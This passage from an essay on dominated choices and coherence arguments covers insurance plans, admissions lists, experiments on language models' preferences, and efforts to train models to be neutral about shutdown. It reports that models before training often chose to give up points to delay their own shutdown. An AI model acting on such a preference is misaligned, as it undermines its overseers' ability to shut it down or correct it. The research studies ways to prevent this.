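Liu and Sydnor (2022) report in *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans* that firms often offer employees a dominated health plan. At 65% of firms, the high-deductible plan had a lower maximum yearly cost than the lower-deductible plan. At roughly half, it was financially better across a wide range of medical needs. Choosing it typically saved an employee more than $500 a year on average, often with no increase in financial risk. Liu and Sydnor suggest that the high-deductible plan is often financially better because the two plans differ greatly in average cost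 and employers pass the difference on to employees.

These figures describe only what employers offer, but *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance* (2024) cites several studies, including Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2017), as evidence that many people choose dominated plans and overpay for their cover. It then uses administrative records from 2014 to 2017 and a survey to explain why, among employees of a large public university, these choices are linked to another puzzle, that many people forgo money their employer would add to their retirement savings.

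The cheaper plan may not be better by the employee's own standards, since someone who couldn't find $1,500 at short notice has a reason to pay more for a small deductible. Similarly, saving nothing for retirement is dominated if an employer adds a dollar for each dollar saved and the employee can immediately withdraw both without a penalty. But if the money is locked away until retirement, saving nothing may be undominated for someone who needs the cash this month.

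Many employees have no such reason and just haven't done the arithmetic. The effort is rarely a good excuse, since an hour's reading with a one-in-four chance of saving $500 saves $125 on average. But a bad choice in one year doesn't have to come from a bad policy. An employee who compares plans every third year and renews in the other years will sometimes hold a dominated plan, but comparing them every year would take her more time.

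### Ranked lists in centralised admissions

In many countries, applicants to schools or universities submit a ranked list of programmes to a central office. Under a common procedure called deferred acceptance, the office sends each application to the applicant's first choice. Each programme provisionally keeps its best applicants, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest, whose applications go to their next choice. This continues until every applicant either has a place or has no programmes left to try.

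A ranked list is a complete policy because it determines which place an applicant gets for every set of programmes that might admit her. Suppose she prefers medicine to biology and biology to chemistry, but may list only two programmes.

| Programmes that would admit her | Lists medicine, then biology | Lists biology, then medicine | Lists biology, then chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Medicine | Biology | Biology |
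| Biology and chemistry | Biology | Biology | Biology |
| Chemistry only | No place | No place | Chemistry |

Listing biology before medicine is weakly dominated, because listing the same two programmes in her true order is never worse and is sometimes better. Listing biology and chemistry is undominated, because it gets her a place when only chemistry would take her. *Robust Counterfactuals in Centralized Schools Choice Systems* (2025) shows that when the length of the list is unlimited, an applicant can never do better than by ranking every programme truthfully. It also shows that when the length is limited, no list is best in every case, but any list that ranks its programmes out of her true order is dominated.

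A researcher who sees only the list can't easily tell whether it is dominated, since an applicant who puts biology first may prefer biology. A mistake is visible only if it involves two entries, such as the same course with and without a scholarship, that nearly everyone would rank the same way. Even then, an applicant who is certain that she won't win the scholarship expects to lose nothing by leaving out the entry that includes it. *Robust Counterfactuals* assumes that applicants avoid dominated lists and uses the lists to infer what they prefer. If some applicants do submit dominated lists, their errors will look like unusual tastes.

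### The stated preferences of language models

Researchers can ask a language model the same question thousands of times, which makes it easier to check its answers for consistency. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 23 models, 18 open-source and 5 proprietary. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. In each prompt, they described two outcomes, asked the model which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers into a probability of choosing each outcome.

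They then fitted a utility to each outcome, allowing for noise. In their model, the utility of outcome *x* varies from one answer to the next around a mean μ(*x*) with variance σ²(*x*), so that

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ converts the standardised difference into a probability using the normal distribution. The better a model scored on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the better this formula predicted its choices. The value it put on a gamble also came closer to the average of the utilities of the gamble's possible results.

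Mazeika and colleagues tested transitivity by sampling sets of three outcomes and calculating how likely a model's preferences were to form a cycle. For the largest models, the probability was below 1%, far below the 25% expected from random choices, where two of the eight possible combinations of choices between the three pairs are cycles. But 500 outcomes make about 20.7 million sets of three, so a rate of 1% would leave about 207,000 cycles that someone could try to exploit.

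The evidence on completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models chose more decisively. They call decisiveness one proxy for completeness, but an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes has complete preferences and would score low on it. A model that splits its answers evenly between two outcomes could be indifferent between them or, like the collector with her egg and album, have a preferential gap.

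A model's stated preferences also don't determine its policy. If a model says that it prefers a parrot to a bicycle, we still don't know what it would do if someone offered it a series of swaps. Mazeika and colleagues partly tested this with open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, but they still often named something else, and they were only describing a choice rather than making one.

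One result suggests that larger models might be less consistent over time. GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and a larger sum later followed a hyperbolic curve, in which a reward's value drops quickly over the first months of delay and more slowly after that. The curve also fitted larger models' choices better than smaller ones'. Suppose an agent divides a reward's value by one plus the number of months until it arrives. It values $100 in 12 months at about $7.70 and $150 in 13 months at about $10.70, so it will pay a small fee to swap the first for the second. Twelve months later it values them at $100 and $75, and will pay to swap back. A naive agent with these preferences ends up with the original $100 less two fees. The experiment doesn't show that GPT-4o would do this, because every question compared a later sum with money now.

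The link between consistency and test scores does not show that a capable model must be consistent. Larger models may give more consistent answers only because they interpret the descriptions more accurately. The same training could also improve both test scores and consistency even if neither depended on the other.

### Portfolios that are worse on both counts

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, came closer to offering models dominated options. They tested seven open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, from Google, Meta, Mistral AI and Alibaba, and five proprietary ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each prompt described two investment portfolios by their expected return and standard deviation (how widely the return varies) and asked for a one-letter answer. Expected returns ranged from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from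 10% to 55%. The models answered immediately, with no chance to reason first.

All twelve models got a perfect score on prompts where one portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower standard deviation. Buchanan and Foster call the worse portfolio strictly dominated, but it is not dominated state by state. A portfolio with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 20% could easily return 30% in a year when a better one returned 2%. Buchanan and Foster acknowledge that a risk-seeking expected-utility maximiser might choose the riskier portfolio.

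A model could also get a perfect score while sometimes choosing the worse portfolio. Most of the models had a strong bias towards one position. Given two identical portfolios, for example, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4 almost always chose the same letter. Buchanan and Foster therefore asked each question in both orders, averaged out the effect of position, and gave a model full marks if it then leaned towards the better portfolio. Suppose a model's preference for the better portfolio is worth 1 on the log-odds scale and being listed first is worth 2. The model will choose the better portfolio about 95% of the time when it is listed first, but only about 27% when it is listed second. This model would get a perfect score, but a trader who always listed the worse portfolio first could sell it that portfolio about 73% of the time.

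Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over the two orders, so their results have the same weakness. A model that always answered "A" would appear to have no preference between any two outcomes.

Buchanan and Foster tested transitivity on sets of three portfolios in which a model preferred the first to the second and the second to the third, or the reverse. They checked whether it ranked the first and third accordingly. Scores ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 1.000 for four models, while random choices would score 0.5. Scores did not simply rise with capability, since Llama 3.1, which has 8 billion parameters and an older design, scored 0.994. But Buchanan and Foster had to estimate the proprietary models' preferences from repeated answers, so chance could explain some of Haiku's inconsistent rankings.

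A cycle in these answers does not show that the model can be money-pumped, because each question went to it in a separate session, without a record of what it had already turned down. An agent offered all three swaps in one conversation might notice that it was about to pay for what it started with.

The models did worst when Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse on both counts than the other two. The addition should not change how a model compares the original pair, but it did for every model. Scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for the small Llama model. For a single comparison, a score of 0.122 would mean the odds between the original two portfolios had changed by a factor of about 15, and 0.920 by a factor of about 1.2.

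This makes Llama look much more consistent, but its odds respond only weakly to anything. Buchanan and Foster estimate that one extra percentage point of expected return moves Gemma's log-odds by 1.48 and Llama's by only 0.039. Measured in expected return, the shifts are roughly 1.8 percentage points for Gemma and 4.1 for Llama, so Llama looks less consistent than Gemma on this measure.

### Inconsistent errors on longer tasks

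Both experiments used short questions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether models become less consistent when they reason for longer or take more actions. They split a model's error into bias, which is how far its typical answer is from the correct one, and variance, which is how much its answers differ when it tries the same task again:

error = bias² + variance

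"Error-incoherence" is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its answers are right on average but vary.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each task. Error-incoherence was higher on tasks that took more reasoning or more actions. These tasks also tend to be harder, so they also compared attempts at the same task. Attempts with more reasoning or more actions than the median had higher error-incoherence, although they were about as successful as the others.

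The effect of model size was mixed. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made more consistent errors on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose as model size increased, though Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. They also trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function step by step. Larger models came closer to the minimum, but bias fell faster than variance, so a larger share of the remaining error was inconsistent.

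Part of the effect of size could come from the measure itself. Suppose a model passes a programming test with probability *p*, where passing counts as 1 and failing as 0. Its average squared error is 1 − *p* and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so its error-incoherence, the variance divided by the error, is *p*. If the model improves from passing 10% of the time to 90%, its error-incoherence rises from 0.1 to 0.9, although its variance is 0.09 in both cases. This can't explain the result for longer tasks, because models succeed less often on those.

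Error-incoherence also differs from the incoherence that the coherence argument describes. If the pizza diner accepts all three swaps every night, she makes the same mistake each time, so her error-incoherence is 0 even though her policy is dominated. An agent could also have consistent preferences but carry them out unreliably. Unreliable execution can still waste as much as circular preferences do, and an agent acting in the world often can't undo a bad step. When it can try again, averaging over its attempts helps. Hägele and colleagues combined up to 32 answers from o4-mini to each science question and found that variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same.

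### Agents trained to have preferential gaps

All of these experiments measured how consistent models already were. Researchers can test whether an agent needs complete preferences to be effective by training gaps into its preferences and measuring how well it performs. Thornley and several colleagues have done this as part of his proposal for solving the shutdown problem, which limits the gaps to comparisons between futures in which the agent is shut down at different times. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proves that, under further conditions, such an agent will not give up anything to change when it is shut down.

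Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, began with simple agents that collect coins on a grid. In one grid, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it moves onto a button that gives it a third. It can reach a coin worth 4 if it presses the button and a coin worth 2 if it doesn't. An ordinary reward for collecting coins would teach it always to press the button. Thornley and colleagues instead want it to press the button half the time, and to collect the best coin it can reach in either case.

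Their reward scheme, called DReST, makes the agent repeat the same grid many times and pays less for a run length that it has chosen too often. On the *i*th run, a coin of value *c* earns

λ^(*n* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, *n* is how often the agent has already chosen this run length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *m* is the most it could collect in a run of this length. Dividing by *m* removes the advantage of the length with the better coin. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the short one on its first two runs. On the third run, the scheme multiplies the reward by 0.9 if it chooses the short length again and by about 1.11 if it chooses the long one. Since every run looks the same to the agent, it can't deliberately alternate, so it does best by choosing each length at random with equal probability.

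Two measures show whether the training has worked. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) writes as

neutrality(π) = −Σ Pr(*L* = *l* | π) log₂ Pr(*L* = *l* | π)

where *L* is the length of the run. With two lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, counting as available only what it could have collected in a run of the length it chose.

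In the grid above, an agent that scores perfectly on both measures collects coins worth 3 on average, while one that always presses the button collects coins worth 4. Randomising would therefore be worse for an agent that wanted only coins. It is not worse by the standards that the training aims to give the agent, because those standards include no comparison between the coin worth 2 in a short run and the coin worth 4 in a long one.

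The first agents learned to be both useful and neutral, but only in a limited setting. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen and colleagues (2026) used two standard algorithms to train neural networks on many grids, then tested them on new ones. The agents scored 0.74 on usefulness with both algorithms, and 0.75 and 0.77 on neutrality. On the new grids, they were 11% and 18% more useful than agents trained with an ordinary reward, which had done better on the training grids. Randomising during training may have helped the neutral agents generalise.

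Cullen and colleagues also trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 prompts. Each prompt offered a good and a bad option with early shutdown and a good and a bad option with late shutdown. They then tested the models on 500 prompts about new kinds of task, and on another 500 in which the model could give something up to make late shutdown more likely.

| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
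|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| Neutrality | 0.009 | 0.998 | 0.709 | 0.999 |
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Share of prompts on which paying was the likeliest answer | 0.594 | 0.006 | 0.530 | 0.000 |

High neutrality alone doesn't prove that an agent has a preferential gap. Llama scored 0.709 before this training, nearly as high as the trained grid agents, perhaps only because its answers were noisy. After training, both models almost never chose a bad option over a good one with the same shutdown time, but they still divided their choices evenly between early and late shutdown, as one would expect if they had a gap. A more direct test would remove the good option with early shutdown. A model with a gap should then sometimes choose the bad early option over the good late one, as Thornley's collector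 may take the album over the egg plus a dollar.

In the prompts about giving up points to delay shutdown, a model can raise its average score by choosing an option that scores worse at each shutdown time. Suppose that if the model does nothing, early and late shutdown are equally likely, and it scores 10 or 20 respectively. If it gives up a point, late shutdown has a probability of 90%, and the scores are 9 and 19. Its average score rises from 15 to 18. Giving up the point would be strictly dominated if the shutdown times were states unaffected by the model's choice, but the choice changes how likely each time is. An agent that wanted only a high score would therefore be wrong to refuse because of dominance, like the student who decides not to study. An agent without preferences between shutdown times has no reason to give up a point for a later one.

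The trained models still gave paying a probability of 23% to 30%, so they had only partly learned the intended behaviour. On 200 further prompts, delaying shutdown led to a better score at each shutdown time as well as on average, so even an agent with the intended gaps should have chosen it. Qwen usually did, but Llama had become less likely to influence shutdown in general, and often favoured the option that was worse by every standard the training was meant to give it.

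## What avoiding dominated policies leaves open about an agent's preferences

Llama's answers to those 200 prompts count as mistakes only because Cullen and colleagues had decided beforehand what the model should care about. An observer who saw only the answers would have to infer the model's aims from them. Knowing that an agent avoids dominated policies does little to help this observer, because agents with very different aims and beliefs also avoid them.

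### Many policies pass

Suppose a relief agency has to choose a supply depot before a storm hits either the north or the south of a country. The choice determines how many tonnes of supplies reach people in time.

| Depot | Storm hits north | Storm hits south |
|---|---|---|
| North | 4 | 0 |
| Central | 3 | 3 |
| South | 0 | 4 |
| Airport | 2 | 2 |

If the agency wants more tonnes to arrive, the central depot strictly dominates the airport. None of the other three options is dominated, even by a random choice among options. An agency that gives the north 90% of the weight will choose the north depot, which it values at 3.6, compared with 3 for the central depot. An agency that gives the north 10% will choose the south depot, and one that weighs the regions equally will choose the central depot. All three agencies avoid dominated options, though one sends everything to the north and another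 sends everything to the south.

Repeating the problem leaves even more plans undominated. Suppose one storm comes each year for ten years, the agency learns nothing useful about where the next will go, and it cares about the total number of tonnes delivered. It has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 fixed plans. Every plan that ever uses the airport is dominated, because using the central depot instead would deliver one more tonne that year wherever the storm went. That leaves 3¹⁰ = 59,049 plans. None of these dominates another, because either of any two plans will deliver less than the other if the storms go the wrong way in the years when they differ. Avoiding dominated plans therefore rules out about 94% of the plans, but the agency can still always use the north depot, always use the south depot, or alternate between them.

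### One policy, many combinations of belief and value

Even an observer who knew the exact weights could not tell what the agency believes. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities it gives to a storm in the north and the south, and let *k*₁ and *k*₂ be the value it puts on each tonne delivered there. A depot that delivers *x*₁ tonnes in the north or *x*₂ in the south has an expected utility of

*p*₁*k*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*k*₂*x*₂

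Each probability appears only as part of a product with a value, so two agencies can have the same weights for different reasons.

| Agency | Probability of north | Value of a tonne in north | Probability of south | Value of a tonne in south | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 and 1 |
| Second | 0.2 | 5 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1 and 1 |

The second agency expects the storm to go south, but it thinks a tonne would do four times as much good in the north, perhaps because people there have no other supplies. Both agencies value the central depot at 6 and each of the others at 4. They would also agree about any proposed new depot.

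We can't tell the agencies apart by watching how they respond to evidence either. Suppose both see a forecast that is four times as likely to appear when a storm is heading north. The first agency's probability for the north rises to 80% and the second's to 50%. But the ratio of the weights is now 4 to 1 for both, so both switch to the north depot.

An observer might try comparing the storm with a lottery by offering each agency a choice. The first option is an extra tonne that arrives only if the storm hits the north. The second is an extra tonne that arrives with a known probability *q*, wherever the storm hits. With the original weights, the first option is worth 1 and the second is worth 2*q* to both agencies, so both are indifferent when *q* is 0.5. The second agency therefore chooses as if it thought a northern storm was 50% likely, though it thinks the probability is 20%.

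The observer would learn more from a choice without uncertainty. If a storm had already hit both regions, the first agency would be indifferent about where to send a spare tonne. The second would send it north unless it could get more than four tonnes to the south instead. The observer could then divide each weight by the value of a tonne to recover the probabilities. This assumes that a tonne is worth as much in each region when the storm hits both as when it hits only one.

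Another way to tell the agencies apart is to assume something about their beliefs. Bales suggests that advanced AI systems may be fairly well calibrated, so that their probabilities roughly match the evidence. If records show that one storm in five hits the north and the agency knows this, equal weights would mean that it values a tonne four times as much there.

Savage's theorem derives a single prior by using utilities that do not change from state to state. An observer who represented the second agency this way would get a prior that gives the north a probability of 0.5. The observer would then predict the agency's choices of depot correctly but misdescribe the agency's beliefs.

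### Any behaviour maximises something

So far we have assumed that the agencies care about tonnes delivered. If an observer can attribute any values to an agent, even circular trades can look consistent. Bales describes an agent that, like the pizza diner, pays to trade in a circle, from an apple to a banana to a carrot and back to an apple. But the agent might prefer a banana to an apple at the first trade, a carrot to a banana at the second, and an apple to a carrot at the third. "An apple at time 3" is a different outcome from "an apple at time 1", so these preferences are not circular.

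The same move works for any policy. A history, in this context, is everything that happens from beginning to end, including the agent's own actions. Take any policy π, and give a utility of 1 to every history in which the agent does exactly what π prescribes and 0 to every other history. Then

v(π, *s*) = 1 for every state *s*

and no policy can score higher than 1. Nothing dominates π, even weakly, and π is optimal for every prior. Leike and Hutter made every policy undominated by adding enough possible environments. Here the states stay the same, and only the utilities change.

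Rohin Shah used a similar construction, with one unit of utility for each prescribed action, to argue that the coherence theorems cannot show that an intelligent agent has goals in the ordinary sense. One of his examples is a robot that does nothing but twitch at random. It maximises the utility function that rewards exactly those twitches, but it isn't trying to bring anything about, and it has no reason to gather resources or prevent anyone from switching it off.

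Shah grants that nobody would build such a robot to do useful work, but he points out that this is a fact about the people who build machines. He also thinks the robot could in principle be intelligent, since it might contain a part that predicts the world very accurately but has no effect on what the robot does.

Grace illustrates the same freedom with a traveller who pays to go to Paris and then pays to come home. An airline could claim to have money-pumped her, since she is back where she started with less money. She wouldn't mind, because she wanted to spend time in Paris. Omohundro's driver, who burns fuel going round three cities, wouldn't mind either if he enjoyed the drive.

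Bales concludes that knowing an AI system will act as if it maximised expected utility is not enough, by itself, to predict anything about what it will do. He therefore rejects the premise, in his version of the coherence argument, that this knowledge helps people make useful predictions.

Richard Ngo argued in 2019 that the difficulty arises when writers move from preferences to observed behaviour. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concern hypothetical choices between lotteries at one moment, whereas the prediction about AI concerns what a system will do over time. To apply the axioms to behaviour, one must first decide what counts as an outcome.

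If an outcome is a whole history, only one outcome ever happens, and some ranking always puts it at the top. The theory excludes some ordinary goals if an outcome is instead a snapshot of the world at one moment. Ngo gives the example of an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. There may be no snapshot that contains enough information to show whether she has succeeded.

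Snapshots don't reliably reveal circular preferences either. A driver who returns to San Francisco is older and has new memories, so strictly speaking he is not in the state he left. His preferences look circular only if an observer ignores these differences, and the axioms don't specify which differences to ignore. Ngo recommended replacing formal coherence as a predictor of behaviour with a looser notion of goal-directedness.

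### Taking the agent's aims as given

Yudkowsky's essay on Arbital takes an agent's preferences as given and does not try to derive them from the theorems. He allows that someone may prefer some apples to others. Once she has said what she prefers, he asks whether her trades leave her with less of it than she could have had. Robert's sole concern with saving lives was also an assumption.

He applies the same approach to people with Allais preferences, who might say they value the comfort of feeling certain while they decide. He sees nothing mathematically wrong with this, but it means they care more about their feelings during the decision than about what they are deciding. He finds that believable when someone is buying a stuffed animal, and much less so when millions of dollars or human lives are at stake.

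This answers the triviality objection by adding information that the dominance test does not supply. We can get that information from people by asking them. It could also come from how an AI system was trained, since training that scores results is unlikely to produce a system that values circular trades for their own sake. Shah accepts that such arguments can give good reason to expect goal-directed systems, and objects only to the claim that the theorems alone establish this.

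Grace looks for the missing information inside the agent. She imagines two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and each blocks the other's trip. Both cars are stationary, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle their disagreement.

A twitching creature could likewise have internal preferences that conflict with its twitching, even though some utility function fits every twitch. Grace thinks such conflicts can push the creature towards consistency whether or not its behaviour looks coherent from outside. To use this reply, an observer needs evidence about the mechanism that produces the behaviour, and Grace admits it isn't obvious what inside a creature should count as a preference.

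### Which differences between outcomes count

The philosopher John Broome, whose work Bales cites on this problem, proposed a limit on how finely one may divide outcomes. Two outcomes count as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. People can reasonably care about the differences between a week in Paris and a week at home. But a mushroom slice that has been through three swaps differs from the original only in how it reached the diner. If she has no good reason to care about that, the two slices are the same outcome, and her preferences are circular after all.

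This limit makes the axioms constrain an agent's preferences again, but it requires a judgement about what an agent may reasonably care about. Gustafsson makes the same kind of judgement when he allows two outcomes to differ in fairness but not in whether the agent kept to a plan. The judgement may be of little use for predicting AI, because a badly trained system might care about the number of swaps even if no rational person would.

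A reader of Ngo's argument proposed a grouping better suited to prediction, in which two histories count as the same outcome if no process that shapes agents is likely to distinguish them. For example, neither a designer nor a training method is likely to care which random sequence of twitches a robot performs. All such sequences are then the same outcome, so no utility function can rank the robot's actual sequence above the rest. The robot could still count as a maximiser if it valued twitching in general or was indifferent to everything. But the proposal rules out a utility function that rewards one exact history, because it adds a claim about what designers and training processes respond to.

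### Simple utility functions

Another approach is to treat simple utility functions as more likely than complicated ones. Bales mentions that advanced AI systems might have simple ones because these may take less computation, or because successful agents may generally have a bias towards simplicity. Suppose a robot makes 30 random twitches, each to the left or the right. A function that rewards only that history has to specify one of 2³⁰ (about a billion) possible sequences, while a function that gives a chess program one point for every win doesn't have to list any moves.

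But a simple function need not describe a goal in the world. For example, "one point for every twitch" is about as short as "one point for every win". We also cannot use simplicity to determine whether an agent is good at getting what it wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that favouring simpler models of human decision-making does not rule out the hypothesis that people act against their own preferences.

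For example, if the relief agency chooses the central depot, it might want as many tonnes as possible to arrive and be good at choosing. It might instead want as few as possible to arrive and always choose the option it should like least. Maximising U and minimising −U produce the same choices, and the two descriptions are almost equally short. To prefer the first description, an observer has to assume that the agency is somewhat competent, as well as favour simpler descriptions.

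*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, grants that every object perfectly maximises some utility function, namely one that gives 1 to the actual effects of its behaviour and 0 to any others. But it argues that if it is a good idea for someone to model an agent as an expected-utility maximiser, the agent's behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to that person. The twitching robot is consistent with this claim, because nobody can write down its utility function without already knowing the twitches, so the function predicts nothing. By contrast, someone who knows that a strong chess program aims to win can predict that it will probably beat a weak player, even if they can't predict its moves.

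### Measuring goal-directedness

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, proposed a numerical measure. They compare two ways of generating a policy. One draws a reward function at random and then picks a policy that is close to optimal for it. The other draws the policy itself at random. A policy's goal-directedness is

G(π) = P(π | random reward, near-optimal policy) / P(π | random policy)

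A version of Turner and colleagues' example with situations X and Y shows how this differs from the dominance test. At each step, the agent can stay in its current situation or move to the other one. The reward depends only on which situation the agent is in. For simplicity, the first method picks the exactly optimal policy.

| Policy | Chance if drawn at random | Chance if optimal for a random reward | G |
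|---|---|---|---|
| Go to X and stay | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Go to Y and stay | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Stay wherever it starts | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Move at every step | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

All four policies are undominated for some utility function over histories, but only two are likely to come from an agent with a preference between X and Y. This difference depends on the assumption that rewards attach to situations. If each whole history had a separate random reward instead, moving at every step would be best as often as staying in X or settling in Y, for an agent that started in X.

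Xu and Rivera tested the idea on 10,000 randomly generated environments, each with ten situations and four actions. They computed the best policy for half of the environments and assigned random policies to the other half, then trained a classifier to tell the best policies from the random ones. The most useful clue was whether the policy chose actions that left the agent where it was, followed by how many situations it kept within reach. Policies that scored as more goal-directed left the agent in place less often and kept more situations within reach.

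They also tried a similar method on LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained some copies on mathematics problems using feedback on only one token (a word or part of a word) in each text, and other copies using feedback on every token. A classifier that used the models' internal activity could tell the two kinds apart even when the models had trained on a different set of problems. It placed copies given feedback on ten tokens per text between the two.

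The test on language models gives only weak evidence about goals. It shows that the classifier can detect how sparse the feedback was, and feedback on one token is very different from a goal that takes many steps to reach. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that researchers define goal-directedness in different ways, which makes it hard to establish the right answer for any system.

### Behaviour without the procedure

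An agent's choices can match a prior it never used, just as Robert's matched a price he had never thought of. Suppose a third relief agency, like Yanç's retailer, judges each option by its worst-case expected result, with the probability of a northern storm anywhere from 20% to 80%. That result is 3 tonnes delivered for the central depot, 2 for the airport and 0.8 for each of the others. The agency chooses the central depot, as would an agency that put the probability at exactly 50%, but it never settled on a single probability.

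In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue that standards of good performance give very little guidance about which beliefs to hold or how to make decisions. The complete class theorem and related results concern how an observer can model an agent's behaviour. They don't require the agent to write down precise probabilities and utilities, or to search for the policy with the highest expected utility.

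*Winning isn't enough* describes an agent that states its beliefs as ranges of probabilities and uses Dynamic Strong Maximality, Petersen's rule for incomplete preferences, to find the permissible plans. It can choose between these plans on other grounds, such as the best worst case, the smallest possible regret or respect for moral constraints. Since this agent avoids dominated policies, an opponent who prefers precise probabilities needs a different argument against it, and Clifton and DiGiovanni suggest that one might appeal to simplicity.

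Readers disagreed in the comments about whether the prior that fits an agent's behaviour must be among the beliefs the agent considers reasonable. One argued that it must, because an agent might have to bet on almost any question. To avoid dominated plans, the agent has to fix its odds in advance, and its own rule allows only bets at odds within the range it considers reasonable. The opposing view was that the prior is only a mathematical device for describing behaviour. The case of the two relief agencies with equal weights somewhat supports this view, since an agent's betting odds can reflect how much it values the prize in each state as well as how likely it thinks the state is.

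Imprecise beliefs still leave the agent with some plans to reject. Suppose, in a version of another reader's example, that a donor intends to give $1,000 to a cause, and her adviser has no idea whether each dollar does good or harm. The adviser is about to read a report that is equally likely to raise or lower her estimate of the good done per dollar by an amount *d*. If *v* is her estimate beforehand, the two plans are worth:

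- Give $1,000 whatever the report says: 1,000*v*.
- Give $2,000 if the report is favourable and nothing if it is not: 0.5 × 2,000 × (*v* + *d*) = 1,000*v* + 1,000*d*.

The second plan is better by 1,000*d* whatever *v* is, even if *v* is negative, so the adviser should prefer it although she can't say whether the cause deserves any money. But if the chance of a favourable report is itself uncertain, she may be unable to keep the expected donation at exactly $1,000. A reply in the comments added that the research could have side effects, so she may still be unable to compare doing the research with not doing it.

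Clifton and DiGiovanni also consider whether other standards of performance could settle what the dominance test leaves open. Some methods are sure to approach the best possible results after enough attempts, but that doesn't help someone whose first serious mistake would be irreversible. A method with a good record may fail on a new problem if the causes involved are different, and judging whether they are requires beliefs that the record alone can't justify. They conclude that people need principles they accept for reasons other than performance, such as Occam's razor, which gives simpler hypotheses more weight.

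One commenter objected that nobody claims avoiding dominated strategies settles every decision. The authors replied that they had often encountered the broader idea that people can choose between theories of belief and decision by asking which performs best.

### Using the test when the goals are known

Suppose an inspector has good reason to believe the relief agency when it says it wants to get as many tonnes as possible to people hit by the storm. If the agency chooses the airport, the inspector can call this a mistake without knowing where the agency expects the storm to go, because the central depot would get one more tonne to people whichever region the storm hits. The inspector also does not need to know whether the agency cares more about one region than the other, as long as it values deliveries in both. A saboteur who wanted as few tonnes as possible to arrive would make a mistake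 by choosing the central depot.

Once the inspector knows the goal, it can also use the agency's other choices to narrow down how likely the agency thinks each storm is. Suppose the agency values tonnes in both regions equally and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule. It moves from the central depot to the northern one when it thinks a northern storm is more than three times as likely as a southern one. If it keeps the central depot after a forecast that doubles the odds of a northern storm, those odds were at most 1.5 to 1 before the forecast. If it would move after a forecast that quadruples them, they were at least 0.75 to 1. So before any forecast, the agency gave a northern storm a probability between about 43% and 60%.
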